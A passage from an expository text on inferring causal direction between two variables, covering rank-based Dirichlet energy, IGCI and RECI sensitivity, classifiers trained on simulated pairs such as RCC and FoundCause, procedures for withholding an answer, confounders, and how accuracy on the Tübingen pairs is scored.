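Daniušis's method, published in October 2026, needs neither a regression nor a count of bits. It first replaces every value by its rank, so that both variables are spread evenly. It then treats the data points as the nodes of a graph and connects each pair with a weight Wᵢⱼ, which is the similarity of their ranks in X under a Gaussian kernel, as in HSIC. The Dirichlet energy from X to Y is

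½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where v is the scaled rank in Y. It is low when points that are close in X are also close in Y. The method calculates the energy in both directions and chooses the lower.

For example, five points on a slightly lopsided parabola might have Y ranks of 5, 3, 1, 2 and 4 when sorted by X. With the weights simplified to 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, the energy from X to Y is 2² + 2² + 1² + 2² = 13. When sorted by Y, the points jump between the two arms of the parabola. Their X ranks are 3, 4, 2, 5 and 1, so the energy from Y to X is 1² + 2² + 3² + 4² = 30. The energy is lower from X to Y, so the method correctly picks X as the cause.

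Because the method uses ranks, taking logarithms or changing units cannot alter its answer. This removes one of the main weaknesses of IGCI and RECI, but ranks also discard the information that IGCI relies on. If Y is an exact increasing function of X, their ranks are identical and the energies are equal. With a very small bandwidth, the method amounts to RECI applied to ranks with a perfect regressor.

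Daniušis proves that the method finds the right direction for non-invertible functions if the noise and the bandwidth are small enough and the sample is large enough. For functions that always rise, this is guaranteed only under further conditions, including that the ranks of the effect are on average no harder to predict than those of the cause. Daniušis chose the bandwidth to maximise accuracy on 300 separate simulated pairs, so that choice is not neutral. The method's main attraction is speed, as it handles a million points in about 0.6 seconds.

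### How much the answer depends on scaling, reference and estimator

Most of these methods require choices that cannot be made from the data alone, and different choices can reverse the inferred direction. Mooij and colleagues tested many versions of IGCI on four collections of simulated pairs. No version did well with the uniform reference. With the Gaussian reference, results ranged from below chance on the standard collection to over 90 percent on one where the cause was nearly Gaussian. IGCI should have done best on the collection with little noise, but it did not, apparently because the functions there were either nearly linear or not invertible.

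IGCI's performance on real pairs also depended on how the entropy was estimated. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data reduced the accuracy of some versions to chance or below. One of the more robust versions amounts to comparing each variable's standard deviation with its range. Mooij and colleagues concluded that IGCI's performance varied in ways they did not fully understand.

Later tests show that IGCI is not the only method with this problem. The accuracies below are percentages from Daniušis, except those for SLOPE and RDMDL, which are from Brogueira and Figueiredo. The two RECI columns are for the two versions described above.

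| Simulated pairs | IGCI, uniform | IGCI, Gaussian | RECI, cubic term | RECI, polynomials | SLOPE | RDMDL | Dirichlet energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 20 | 100 | 18 | 92 | 18 | 49 | 100 |
| Location-scale noise | 46 | 98 | 22 | 85 | 21 | 47 | 100 |
| Location-scale noise, S-shaped curves | 34 | 99 | 44 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 84 |
| Multiplied uniform noise | 11 | 100 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 100 |
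| Random functions | 37 | 38 | 44 | 57 | 45 | 47 | 65 |
| Polynomials with various kinds of noise | 92 | 68 | 85 | 85 | 89 | 89 | 61 |

An accuracy of 4 or 11 percent means that the score separates the two directions very well but with the wrong sign. The perfect results of IGCI with the Gaussian reference are also suspect, because a control that used only the two marginal distributions scored at least 92 percent on the collections in the first four rows. RDMDL's accuracy depends on its histogram rule. Replacing the Freedman–Diaconis rule with the older Sturges rule raised accuracy from 49 to 76 percent on additive noise and from 47 to 69 percent on location-scale noise, although Brogueira and Figueiredo describe the method's performance as not overly sensitive to this choice.

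Scaling matters for RECI in the same way. Blöbaum and colleagues found that it did poorly on nearly Gaussian simulated pairs when they scaled the variables to between 0 and 1, and much better when they scaled them to variance 1. On real pairs, scaling to variance 1 gave slightly worse results.

In defence of the methods, Daniušis and colleagues argue that a reference is unavoidable, because someone has to decide which features of a distribution are only location and scale and which carry information. Janzing and colleagues limit their justification of IGCI to noise-free relations and describe the extension to noisy ones as preliminary. On this view, poor results on noisy simulations do not refute the principle. Janzing, Mooij and Schölkopf co-wrote both the original IGCI paper and the critical tests, so the method's critics include its developers.

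The reply is a fair defence of the theory, but it is little help with ordinary data, which are noisy and come without a reference distribution. IGCI is best kept for nearly exact relations that are clearly curved, such as the relation between two instruments' readings of the same process. The other methods are worth repeating with both scalings and at least two kinds of curve or histogram rule, to check whether the inferred direction depends on these settings.

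## Methods trained on many example pairs

Every method so far relies on an asymmetry that a person specified, such as independent residuals or a shorter description. The alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two directions apart, using thousands of data sets whose causal direction is known. Each whole data set is one training example, labelled "X causes Y" or "Y causes X". Swapping its two columns gives a second example with the opposite label.

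Real pairs with a known direction are scarce. The Tübingen collection has about a hundred, which is very few for training a classifier, so most of the examples have to be artificial. Whoever programs the simulation then decides what the causes and mechanisms look like.

### The 2013 cause-effect pairs challenge

In 2013, ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine-learning competitions, held a public contest on the problem. *Cause Effect Pairs in Machine Learning* (Guyon, Statnikov and Batu, 2019) describes the contest and its results. Contestants received labelled pairs, some of which were real measurements from fields such as ecology and medicine, while others were fully artificial or mixed real variables to produce an artificial effect. In some pairs neither variable caused the other, because they were independent or shared only a confounder.

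Contestants gave each pair a number meant to be high if A causes B, low if B causes A and near zero if neither causes the other. The organisers scored these numbers by averaging two areas under the ROC curve (AUCs). The first is the probability that a pair in which A causes B gets a higher number than a pair of any other kind. The second is the probability that a pair in which B causes A gets a lower number than a pair of any other kind. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

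This score is different from accuracy. If half of the pairs have no causal relation, a method that always gets the direction right in the other half but gives the non-causal pairs +1 or −1 at random would score only 0.83.

The winning team, ProtoML, scored 0.820 on 4,050 test pairs with about 9,000 automatically generated features. The runner-up, described in *Conditional distribution variability measures for causality detection* (Fonollosa, 2016), came close with 43. The paper reports that the most useful new feature was based on a relaxed version of the additive noise assumption. This feature shifts the distribution of Y at each value of X to have mean zero, then measures how much the distribution's shape varies with X. If X is the cause, the variation should be small but need not be zero. Adding this feature in both directions to 21 standard ones raised the score from 0.742 to 0.779, and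 using all 43 raised it to 0.820 in a version submitted after the deadline. The classifier used gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones.

All the leading entries did worse on real pairs than on artificial ones:

| Team | Overall rank | Score on real pairs | Score on artificial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoML | 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Jarfo (Fonollosa) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
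| HiDLoN | 3 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Domcastro & Sayani | 6 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Real pairs may be harder, but the classifiers may also have learned peculiarities of the artificial data. Guyon and colleagues found a hint in favor of the second explanation when they reduced Fonollosa's classifier to three features, using only numerical pairs with little noise and at least 1,000 points. One feature was the variation in shape, and the other two came from the entropies of the single variables, the idea behind IGCI. They suspect that entropy worked well because most of the functions in the artificial data were invertible, as IGCI assumes.

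### From a cloud of points to a fixed list of numbers

A standard classifier needs the same number of inputs for every example, but data sets differ in size and their points come in no particular order. The contestants solved this by designing features by hand. In *The Randomized Causation Coefficient*, Lopez-Paz, Muandet and Recht (2014) replaced these with random features. Their method, RCC, won the prize for the fastest code in a follow-up contest, where it scored 0.72 in about five minutes, while Fonollosa's program scored 0.83 in about half an hour.

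Each RCC feature is an average over all points of

cos(w₁x + w₂y + b),

where w₁, w₂ and b are random numbers that stay the same for every data set. Take the six points from the earlier example in which Y is X² plus or minus 0.5. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = 0, the feature is −0.04, and after swapping the columns it is −0.15. One such number means little, but a thousand of them describe the shape of the cloud in detail. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited features and data, they determine the joint distribution completely. RCC also calculates such features for X alone and for Y alone.

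Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, trained a random forest on these features, using 10,000 simulated pairs of 1,000 points each, presented in both column orders. Their simulator drew the cause from a mixture of Gaussians, passed it through a random smooth curve and added Gaussian noise. The method had no explicit test for independent residuals, but every training pair followed an additive noise model.

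The classifier was right for 82 percent of 82 Tübingen pairs. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had first tuned the simulator so that its pairs resembled the Tübingen ones, without looking at the labels, so the result applies to a classifier prepared for this collection. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes a version whose simulator was independent of the experiments. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also trained RCC on the challenge's 16,199 labelled pairs for other tasks, and it distinguished confounded pairs from causal ones with 80 percent accuracy.

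Their theory treats each training pair as a draw from a "mother distribution" of data sets and labels. As the number of data sets and the number of points in each grow, the error approaches the lowest that the chosen type of classifier can achieve. The guarantee holds only if new pairs come from the same mother distribution, and it does not cover random forests. A support vector machine, which meets the theory's conditions, scored 77 percent on the Tübingen pairs.

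Neural networks can learn the features themselves. Brogueira and Figueiredo tried four ways of presenting a data set to a network:

- as one long list of numbers
- point by point, with the same small network applied to each point and only the largest value of each resulting feature kept
- as a graph that connects neighbouring points
- as a picture of the scatterplot

The picture worked best. It also makes the number and order of the points irrelevant, although the point-by-point version shares that advantage.

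### Networks pretrained on simulated data

More recent networks take the whole table of data as input and estimate the causal graph in one pass. Researchers call this amortised causal discovery, because the network is trained once for all later uses. Most of these networks handle many variables, with a pair as the smallest case, but some cannot be used on pairs. SEA, for instance, combines the results of older algorithms on small groups of variables, and its released version needs at least five variables.

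Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained FoundCause, a network of this kind with about 139 million parameters, only on simulated data. Training ran for 300 rounds of about 15,200 data sets each, most of them newly generated. The data sets had 2 to 50 variables and 100 to 599 rows. In each round, about 2,000 were generated specifically as two-variable pairs. Another 200 were pairs whose columns had been shuffled separately, to teach the network that unrelated variables have no arrow between them.

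The simulator covers most of the assumptions in the previous sections. Its functions include straight lines, random neural networks and more than eighteen other families, and noise may be added, multiplied, scaled by the cause or fed into the function itself. It also imitates defects of real data such as rounding, outliers and missing values. These normally affect causes and effects alike, so they do not reveal the direction. But 35 percent of the two-variable data sets receive "Tübingen-like" changes specific to the cause or to the effect. The Tübingen pairs were not in the training data, but the simulator was partly designed with them in mind, which matters for interpreting the network's score of 76.5 percent on 102 of them.

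FoundCause still uses asymmetries that people wrote down. For every two variables, it calculates 45 statistics, including relatives of HSIC, the IGCI score and a comparison of residual variances. Blöbaum and colleagues retrained the network without these statistics and tested it on 14 data sets with many variables. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found and is 1 for a perfect result, fell from 0.53 to 0.17. Removing only the statistics that differ between the two directions lowered the score to 0.51. But with many variables, a network can also infer directions from third variables, so the experiment does not measure how much these statistics matter for a single pair.

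**Hidden confounders.** The network considers eight candidate hidden causes and estimates the probability Sᵢₖ that candidate k influences variable i. It then combines them as

P(i and j are confounded) = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − SᵢₖSⱼₖ).

If one candidate influences X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.5, it contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If another contributes 0.2 and the others contribute nothing, the result is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. FoundCause adjusts this figure using the 45 statistics and reports it separately from the arrows.

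So far this output is weak. Blöbaum and colleagues compared it with CDFM, the pretrained network by Qiao and colleagues, and with FCI, an older method that tests conditional independences and allows for hidden confounders. The table gives the F1 for finding confounded pairs:

| Test data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause's own simulator | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Five semi-artificial networks with influential variables hidden | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
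| 14 benchmark data sets with random variables hidden | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

All of these data sets had many variables, so the figures do not measure how well the network detects a confounder from two columns alone. Retraining the network without the confounder part raised the F1 for arrows from 0.53 to 0.57.

The order of the columns should not affect the answer, and FoundCause's design largely ensures this. However, some of its statistics break ties between equal values at random, so the output can vary between runs on rounded data. For the Tübingen pairs, Blöbaum and colleagues ran the network ten times with random column orders, using a random subset of the rows if the data set was large. They averaged the probability of each direction, X → Y and Y → X, over the runs and chose the direction with the higher average. This procedure gives a direction even when the probability of confounding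 is high. The answer can also depend on the variables' units, because one of the statistics uses their original scales.

### Exchangeability and the simulation of realistic pairs

Simulating pairs is difficult when nobody knows what real mechanisms look like. Brogueira and Figueiredo, in their December 2025 paper, begin by objecting to the assumption of independent draws, which they consider too strict when the mechanism, or the distribution of an unobserved influence, is unknown. They propose exchangeability instead, which requires only that the order of the rows does not matter. They judge that 74.4 percent of the Tübingen data sets are better described this way, 15.3 percent are time series, and the other 10.3 percent have no clear hidden influence with an unknown distribution.

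An earlier theorem by Guo and colleagues shows why this could help with direction. If X causes Y, and the distribution of X is independent of the mechanism that produces Y from X, then past values of Y don't help predict the next X once past values of X are known. For example, the temperatures at known weather stations don't help predict the altitude of the next station if the known stations' altitudes are given. But the known altitudes generally do help predict the next temperature, even when the known temperatures are given, because the distribution of temperatures depends on both the distribution of altitudes and the physics.

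One data set is not enough to test this condition, because it contains only one choice of distribution and mechanism. Guo and colleagues needed many data sets that share a causal direction, and their algorithm uses 100. Brogueira and Figueiredo instead use exchangeability to simulate artificial pairs. For each pair, their program chooses one distribution for the cause, one for a hidden influence and one of eight families of functions, then generates all the rows. The hidden influence always raises the effect, as a better location raises the rent of a flat of any size, but it is not simply added to or multiplied by the cause.

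They then weighted the possible combinations so that nine existing methods would perform about as well on the artificial pairs as on the Tübingen pairs. To check the result, they left out each method in turn and set the weights using the other eight. The omitted method's accuracy on the two collections differed by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 7 to 18 points for four older artificial collections. SynthNN, an image network trained only on the new data, averaged 67 percent accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, though its results varied considerably with its random starting weights. Singh and colleagues had reached 73 percent in 2017 with a similar network trained directly on Tübingen pairs.

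The artificial pairs do seem more realistic than the older ones, but exchangeability may not be the reason. Once the program has chosen a distribution and a mechanism, it draws the rows of that data set independently. The RCC simulator does the same, and it also chooses a new distribution and curve for each data set. The wider range of hidden influences is at least as likely an explanation. SynthNN's score is also not a fully independent test, because the weights depend on how accurate nine methods were on the Tübingen pairs, which requires the labels, and because Brogueira and Figueiredo chose a setting of the weighting procedure to improve SynthNN's results.

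### Pairs unlike the training data

When an additive noise model fits in only one direction, how much to trust that direction depends on how often real causal relations produce such a fit in the true direction and how often in the wrong one. A classifier can learn this kind of ratio from examples, which is an advantage over a fixed rule, but the ratio it learns is that of its training data. If the simulator that generates those data produces only additive noise, misleading fits occur very rarely, and the classifier will be far too confident about real pairs. Training cannot help with linear Gaussian data, because a neutral simulator generates the same distribution equally often from either causal direction.

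*Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from experiments on pairs. The direction in the test data is identifiable only if the training data reflect suitable assumptions. Training on a mixture of causal models made the networks work on a wider range of data. This is a good reason to use broad simulators like FoundCause's, but they also include cases where different mechanisms produce the same distribution in opposite causal directions. In those cases, the network's answer depends on how often each mechanism occurs in the simulation.

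The evidence is mixed on whether these classifiers work on new kinds of data. After the 2013 challenge, Guyon and colleagues tested classifiers trained on 4,050 of its pairs on 3,648 new pairs, simulated from the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*. Fonollosa's classifier performed well. The others performed less well, although all of them did well after retraining on half of the new pairs. This was a fairly easy test, because the challenge data already included gene measurements from yeast and *E. coli*. Guyon and colleagues conclude that training on real pairs does not necessarily carry over to artificial ones, or the reverse.

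FoundCause is a harsher example, with more than two variables. Its developers tested it on measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in cells, for which biologists have agreed on 17 causal links. On data simulated from those links, the network found all 17 and got 15 directions right. On real measurements without interventions, it found nine links and got one direction right. When the data also included experiments that altered some of the molecules, it found seven links and got six directions right. These are small numbers from one biological system, but they show that a method can do well on a simulated version of a problem and still do poorly on the real one.

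Blöbaum and colleagues also cite CausalArena, a benchmark whose developers say that overlap between training and test simulators is a central difficulty in judging pretrained networks. A high score on simulated pairs may only mean that the two simulators are similar. Before relying on such a network, a user should find out which mechanisms, sample sizes and kinds of noise it was trained on, and test it on simulated pairs that resemble their own data but come from a different simulator.

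## Deciding when to give no answer

Most methods for two variables return a direction for any pair of columns, even when neither variable affects the other. Prakash and colleagues reviewed four software packages and found that two always return a direction. The other two can report a p-value for each direction, which the user must interpret. Newer methods have not solved the problem. Brogueira and Figueiredo, for example, assume for RDMDL that there is no hidden confounder. To make "no answer" a possible result, users have to add checks, starting with whether the model fits the data.

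### Four outcomes of testing both directions

A test of a noise model can accept or reject each direction, which gives four possible outcomes. Accepting a direction means only that the data contain no clear evidence against it.

| | Test rejects Y → X | Test accepts Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Test rejects X → Y | No answer: the model is probably wrong | Evidence that Y causes X |
| Test accepts X → Y | Evidence that X causes Y | No answer: the directions are too alike, or the sample is too small |

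If the test rejects both directions, the noise may not be additive, the curve may fit badly, or there may be a confounder. If it accepts both, the relation may be close to the linear Gaussian case, which is reversible. If it accepts only one, that is evidence for that direction, provided that the wrong direction rarely fits.

Whether a test accepts a model also depends on the sample size. With 30 points, it will accept almost any model. No real relation follows a simple model exactly, so with a million points the test will reject almost all of them. Giving no answer can also mean discarding a correct one, as it would for the altitude and temperature of the weather stations.

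### Setting the threshold

At its usual threshold, an independence test can reject independence too often when applied to residuals, because errors in the fitted curve add some dependence on X. But the test may also reject too rarely, because fitting a least-squares line removes all correlation between the residuals and X, including the small correlation that independent samples would have by chance.

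One remedy is to simulate data for which the fitted model is true. The user adds randomly reshuffled residuals to the fitted curve, fits a new curve to the result and calculates HSIC, then repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that only 5 percent of the simulated data sets exceed, so it accounts for the effect of fitting the curve. Prakash and colleagues use a test of this kind that Sen and Sen published in 2014 for linear models. It checks the shape of the curve and the independence of the residuals together.

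Using such a test in each direction gives the user some control over errors. The procedure can name the wrong direction only if it rejects the true one, which happens in at most about 5 percent of data sets if the model holds in the true direction. If the model doesn't hold, there is no such limit, because the test might reject the true direction every time and accept the false one.

Prakash and colleagues compared this procedure with DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM that fits a line in each direction and always picks the one with less dependent residuals. They simulated 100 data sets of 3000 points for each setting, with X as the cause. The figures are percentages of data sets:

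| Simulated relation | Two tests: right | Two tests: no answer | DirectLiNGAM: right | DirectLiNGAM: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, clearly non-Gaussian | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Straight line, slightly non-Gaussian noise | 70 | 30 | 96 | 4 |
| Straight line, Gaussian | 0 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Mild curve (a power of 1.5) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The two tests never gave a wrong answer. They accepted both directions for the Gaussian data and rejected both for the curve, so the type of result also indicated why they gave no answer. With slightly non-Gaussian noise, the tests withheld 26 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 6.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

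### How stable is the outcome?

Prakash and colleagues also recommend resampling. The user draws rows from the data with replacement, runs both tests again, and repeats this many times to see how often each of the four outcomes occurs. They tried it with linear models on three Tübingen pairs that look roughly linear. The percentages show how often the resamples gave the same result:

| Pair | DirectLiNGAM | Two tests |
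|---|---|---|
| Initial and later speed of a ball on a track, 94 runs | Wrong (61%) | Right (62%) |
| The same with a shorter acceleration zone, 202 runs | Wrong (61%) | Accepted both (50%) |
| Temperature and ozone, 365 days | Wrong (52%) | Rejected both |

For the 94 runs, the tests rejected both directions in another 29 percent of resamples, so even the correct answer came with a warning.

A rate of 62 percent estimates how often the procedure would give that outcome on new data sets of the same size, not the probability that the direction is right. A method can be stable and wrong, as DirectLiNGAM was when it chose the wrong direction in every resample of the simulated curve. The confidence interval around the rate can also mislead, because it covers only the randomness of the resampling. With 1000 resamples, it would extend about three percentage points either side of 62, however few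 runs of the ball there had been.

The procedure is still limited outside linear models. It worked in simulations with post-nonlinear models, but nobody has proved that Sen and Sen's test is valid for them. Prakash and colleagues leave the effects of confounding to future work.

### How many real pairs fit a linear model

Schkoda and Drton test whether a linear model fits without choosing a direction first. In a linear model without a confounder, X and Y are both weighted sums of two independent sources, the cause and the noise. This restricts their moments, which are averages of products such as X²Y. After subtracting the means from X and Y, write down three rows:

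- the averages of X², XY and Y²
- the averages of X³, X²Y and XY²
- the averages of X²Y, XY² and Y³

Each source contributes to all three rows in the same proportions. With only two sources, one row must be a combination of the others, so the determinant of this 3 × 3 table is zero. For example, if Y = X + E, the first two columns are identical. If X is standard Gaussian and Y = X², the determinant is 8, so no linear model without a confounder can produce these data.

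A confounder adds a third source, so the determinant no longer has to be zero. Schkoda and Drton test the linear model with one confounder using similar conditions on higher moments, up to the sixth. They applied both tests to 99 Tübingen pairs at the 5 percent level. The plain linear model passed for 53 pairs and the model with one confounder for 78. If the 78 include all of the 53, then 25 pairs fitted a linear model only with a confounder and 21 fitted neither model. Temperature and ozone fitted only with a confounder, which may explain why Prakash and colleagues' tests rejected both directions.

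These counts depend heavily on the choice of test, since four tests of the plain linear model accepted between 13 and 77 of the 99 pairs. The 25 pairs also do not necessarily have confounders. The test that allows a confounder relies on high moments, which are hard to estimate, so it needs more data to detect a curve, and some curved relations without a confounder may pass it. The plain test can also miss a real confounder. In simulations, it detected confounders less often when they were very strong, probably because the other sources then contributed relatively little to the data.

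### What a hidden confounder does to the test

HSIC methods can sometimes find the causal direction even when there is a confounder. Mooij and colleagues simulated pairs in which X caused Y and a hidden variable influenced both, typically about as strongly as X influenced Y. The methods still did clearly better than chance. But X did cause Y in these simulations, and Mooij and colleagues do not claim that their methods can tell a direct cause from a confounder.

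If there is only a confounder T, the model is

X = u(T) + N₁ and Y = v(T) + N₂,

with T and the two noise terms independent. Suppose X is a thermometer reading, T the true temperature and Y the day's ice cream sales. The thermometer is nearly exact, so N₁ is close to zero and X is almost a copy of T. Sales are then a function of the reading plus independent noise, and an additive noise test will conclude that the reading causes the sales. Yet warming the thermometer by hand would not sell any ice cream.

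When a confounder drives both variables, an additive model usually fits in neither direction if both noise terms are large, and fits in both if everything is linear and Gaussian. So none of the four possible outcomes rules out a confounder.

Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, try to estimate the confounder, T. Their method fits a curve through the scatterplot and assigns each point a position along it, which serves as the estimate of T. The point's distances from the curve in the X and Y directions are the two noise terms. The method chooses positions that make T and the noise terms as independent of one another as possible. Assigning each point to the nearest part of the curve does not work, because it makes the noise depend on T.

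If this succeeds, the method compares the two noise variances. Very little noise in X suggests that X causes Y, very little in Y suggests the reverse, and a lot in both suggests a confounder. If the method cannot make the three independent, X may cause Y while a confounder also affects both. Janzing and colleagues give no threshold for "very little", because there is no mathematical rule for deciding whether a quantity and its measurement count as one variable or two. They prove only part of what the method needs, and only for very low noise and curved relations.

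Data from several hospitals, countries or years can help more. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) describes a test that compares different observations from the same environment. Suppose hospitals differ in how they assign treatments and in how their patients respond, and these differences are unrelated. Without a confounder, one patient's treatment should not help predict the outcome of a second patient at the same hospital once the second patient's own treatment is known. If it does, something hidden probably affects both treatment and outcome.

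### A score that shrinks for confounded pairs

A score that is close to zero whenever there is no direction to find would be useful. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), a preliminary working paper, reports one based on how well a file-compression program shrinks the data. Stienstra simulated 500 pairs in which X caused Y and 500 in which a hidden variable caused both, with matching marginal distributions. The median size of the score was 0.082 for the direct pairs and 0.013 for the confounded ones. The chosen direction was right for 88.6 percent of the direct pairs and 50.6 percent of the confounded ones, which is at chance.

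SLOPE's confidence score, by contrast, was slightly higher when there was no direction to find. On the same 1000 pairs, its median was 0.0145 for the confounded pairs and 0.0088 for the direct ones.

The difference in the compression score is large, but it comes from one simulation. A confounded pair has noise on both variables, so its points may scatter more, and the score may reflect a weak relation rather than confounding. Matching the marginal distributions does not prevent this. The simulation also had no pairs with both a direct effect and a confounder, which are probably common in practice. A confounded pair like the thermometer and the ice cream should get a large score, because it looks just like a direct one.

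The share of confounded pairs also matters, because a large score offers only weak protection when most pairs are confounded. In the simulation, 96 percent of the quarter of pairs with the largest scores were direct. That quarter contained 48 percent of all direct pairs and 2 percent of all confounded ones. If nine in ten of a user's pairs were confounded, only about 73 percent of the pairs with such large scores would be direct, even if the score separated direct from confounded pairs just as well.

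### Answering only the surest pairs

Someone with many pairs can rank them by confidence and answer only the top ones. On 102 Tübingen pairs, Stienstra's method had an accuracy of 74.7 percent, weighted so that related pairs together count as one. Its accuracy was 88.4 percent on the more confident half and 88.9 percent on the top quarter. Accuracy figures that leave out unanswered pairs therefore look better. The top quarter is only 25 pairs, so one more mistake would change its accuracy by about four percentage points if the pairs counted equally. Mooij and colleagues stopped using plots of accuracy against the share of pairs answered, partly because readers could easily read too much into the first few pairs.

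Confidence scores also differ in what they measure. For the additive noise test with p-values, Mooij and colleagues use one divided by −log p, where p is the higher of the two p-values. This score does not depend on how badly the other direction fits. If the p-values are 0.9 and 0.8, the data barely distinguish the directions, but the confidence is 9.5. For the length of an Old Faithful eruption and the wait that follows, the p-values are much further apart, at 0.5 and 4.4 × 10⁻⁹, but the confidence is only 1.4. A user deciding when to give no answer therefore needs both p-values.

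Small samples can also make confidence scores misleading. When Stienstra cut the longer Tübingen pairs to about 30 points, accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to chance, but the scores did not fall to match, so the method often gave wrong answers with high confidence scores. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with confidence, and pairs with scores just above the cut-off for answering did worse than chance.

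A better cut-off is based on how large the score would be if there were no direction. El Bouchattaoui (2026), in *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction*, uses a Gaussian copula to simulate data with a similar overall dependence but no difference between the two directions. In effect, this replaces the ranks of X and Y with Gaussian values that have the right correlation. If the real score is typical of the simulated ones, the method gives no answer. The same approach could work with most other scores, and the cut-off adjusts to the sample size. It protects mainly against ambiguous data and less against confounding, because a confounder can also make the two directions look different.

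### A procedure for deciding

1. Before running anything, list the likely confounders, selection effects and feedback. If one of them could plausibly explain the whole relation and the data cannot exclude it, give no direction.
2. Choose a noise model and a threshold, and test both directions with a test that allows for the fitted curve.
3. If the test rejects both, plot the residuals and try the wider model that the plot suggests. Do not keep trying models until one gives an answer, because every attempt is another chance of a wrong one. If the wider model fails too, give no answer.
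4. If the test accepts both, give no answer. More data may help, but not if the relation is truly reversible.
5. If the test accepts only one, resample the data and repeat the analysis with another regression method. Give a direction only if it survives both, and state that it assumes no hidden confounder.
6. If the method produces only a score, compare the score with simulated data that have no direction, using the same sample size and rounding. Give no answer if the real score is typical of them.

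## How accurate the methods are on real pairs, and how to read the figures

Researchers who want to know how often the methods are right about real measurements nearly all use the Tübingen pairs.

### Where the pairs come from

The collection began as eight data sets for a competition in 2008. Mooij and colleagues extended it to 100 pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, medicine, engineering and economics. It has since grown to 108 pairs. They looked for pairs with a few hundred measurements or more, a substantial causal relation, and a direction obvious from what the variables mean.

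Experiments would have been the best way to establish the directions, but often the original system no longer exists or nobody can manipulate it. Mooij and colleagues instead argued for each direction by imagining an intervention. One pair records the number of cars per day on a German highway and whether the day was a working day. A new public holiday would change the traffic, but ordering thousands of drivers onto the road would not change the type of day.

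Other cases take more argument. Nobody can intervene on the age of an abalone, so Mooij and colleagues treat waiting as the intervention. The recorded ages are counts of shell rings, and making a snail longer might change that count, so the researchers must assume that every snail grew naturally.

Some of the labelled directions are debatable. One pair consists of temperatures inside and outside a house, measured every five minutes for about 56 days. Mooij and colleagues acknowledge that each affects the other, but chose outside → inside because they expected that effect to be stronger. Another pair consists of the daily stock returns of Hang Seng Bank and of HSBC, which owned 60 percent of Hang Seng. The label says that Hang Seng's returns cause HSBC's, again because the opposite influence should be weaker. But news about the Hong Kong market presumably moves both shares on the same day,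 which would make it a confounder. When a method disagrees with the label on such a pair, the label may be wrong.

The pairs are also not independent. Seven of them relate the age of the same abalones to their length, diameter, height and various weights, and a method that gets one right will probably get most of the others right. Mooij and colleagues therefore give each data set a total weight of 1 and divide it equally among its pairs, so each abalone pair counts for 1/7. The temperatures inside and outside the house are the only pair from their source, so that pair has a weight of 1.

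### Four ways to score a method

An invented example test has five pairs, and the first three come from the same source. A positive score means the method favours X → Y, and a score further from zero means more confidence.

| Pair | Weight | True direction | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | X → Y | 0.9 | Right |
| 2 | 1/3 | X → Y | 0.6 | Right |
| 3 | 1/3 | Y → X | −0.5 | Right |
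| 4 | 1 | Y → X | −0.8 | Right |
| 5 | 1 | X → Y | −0.2 | Wrong |

This is a forced decision, because the method has to name a direction for every pair. It gets 4 of the 5 pairs right, so its plain accuracy is 80 percent. Its weighted accuracy, the total weight of the pairs it gets right divided by the total weight of all pairs, is 2/3, or 67 percent.

With only causal pairs, the AUC is the probability that an X → Y pair scores higher than a Y → X pair. In the example, the X → Y pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2, all higher than the −0.5 and −0.8 of the Y → X pairs, so the AUC is 1 even though one decision is wrong. It measures how well the scores separate the two groups, not whether zero is the right place to divide them.

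The area under the decision-rate curve, or AUDRC, rewards a method for knowing when it is right. One ranks the pairs by confidence and calculates the accuracy on the most confident pair, then on the top two, and so on, and averages the results. Here the accuracies are 100, 100, 100, 100 and 80 percent, and the AUDRC is 96 percent. If the one mistake had been the most confident decision, they would have been 0, 50, 67, 75 and 80 percent, with an average of 54. The accuracy under forced decision is 80 percent in both cases. (The example leaves the weights out of the AUC and AUDRC, but researchers can include them.)

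Sometimes a method gives no answer, for instance because its scores for the two directions are equal. Mooij and colleagues count such a pair as wrong, whereas others give it half a point, the average score for a random guess.

### How uncertain a score of 75 percent is

Since pairs from one source tend to stand or fall together, the number of independent tests is closer to 37 than to 100. With 37 tests, the standard error of an accuracy of 75 percent is

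√(0.75 × 0.25 / 37) = 0.071,

and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or 14 percentage points. A method that scores 75 percent might really be right 61 percent of the time or 89 percent of the time.

This is slightly pessimistic, because pairs from one source do carry some separate information. Stienstra estimated the uncertainty by resampling and got an interval from 63.2 to 84.7 percent for a score of 74.7, a margin of about 11 points. The true margin is probably between the two. Changing the answer on a single pair with a weight of 1 moves the score by about 2.7 points, and many published rankings depend on smaller gaps.

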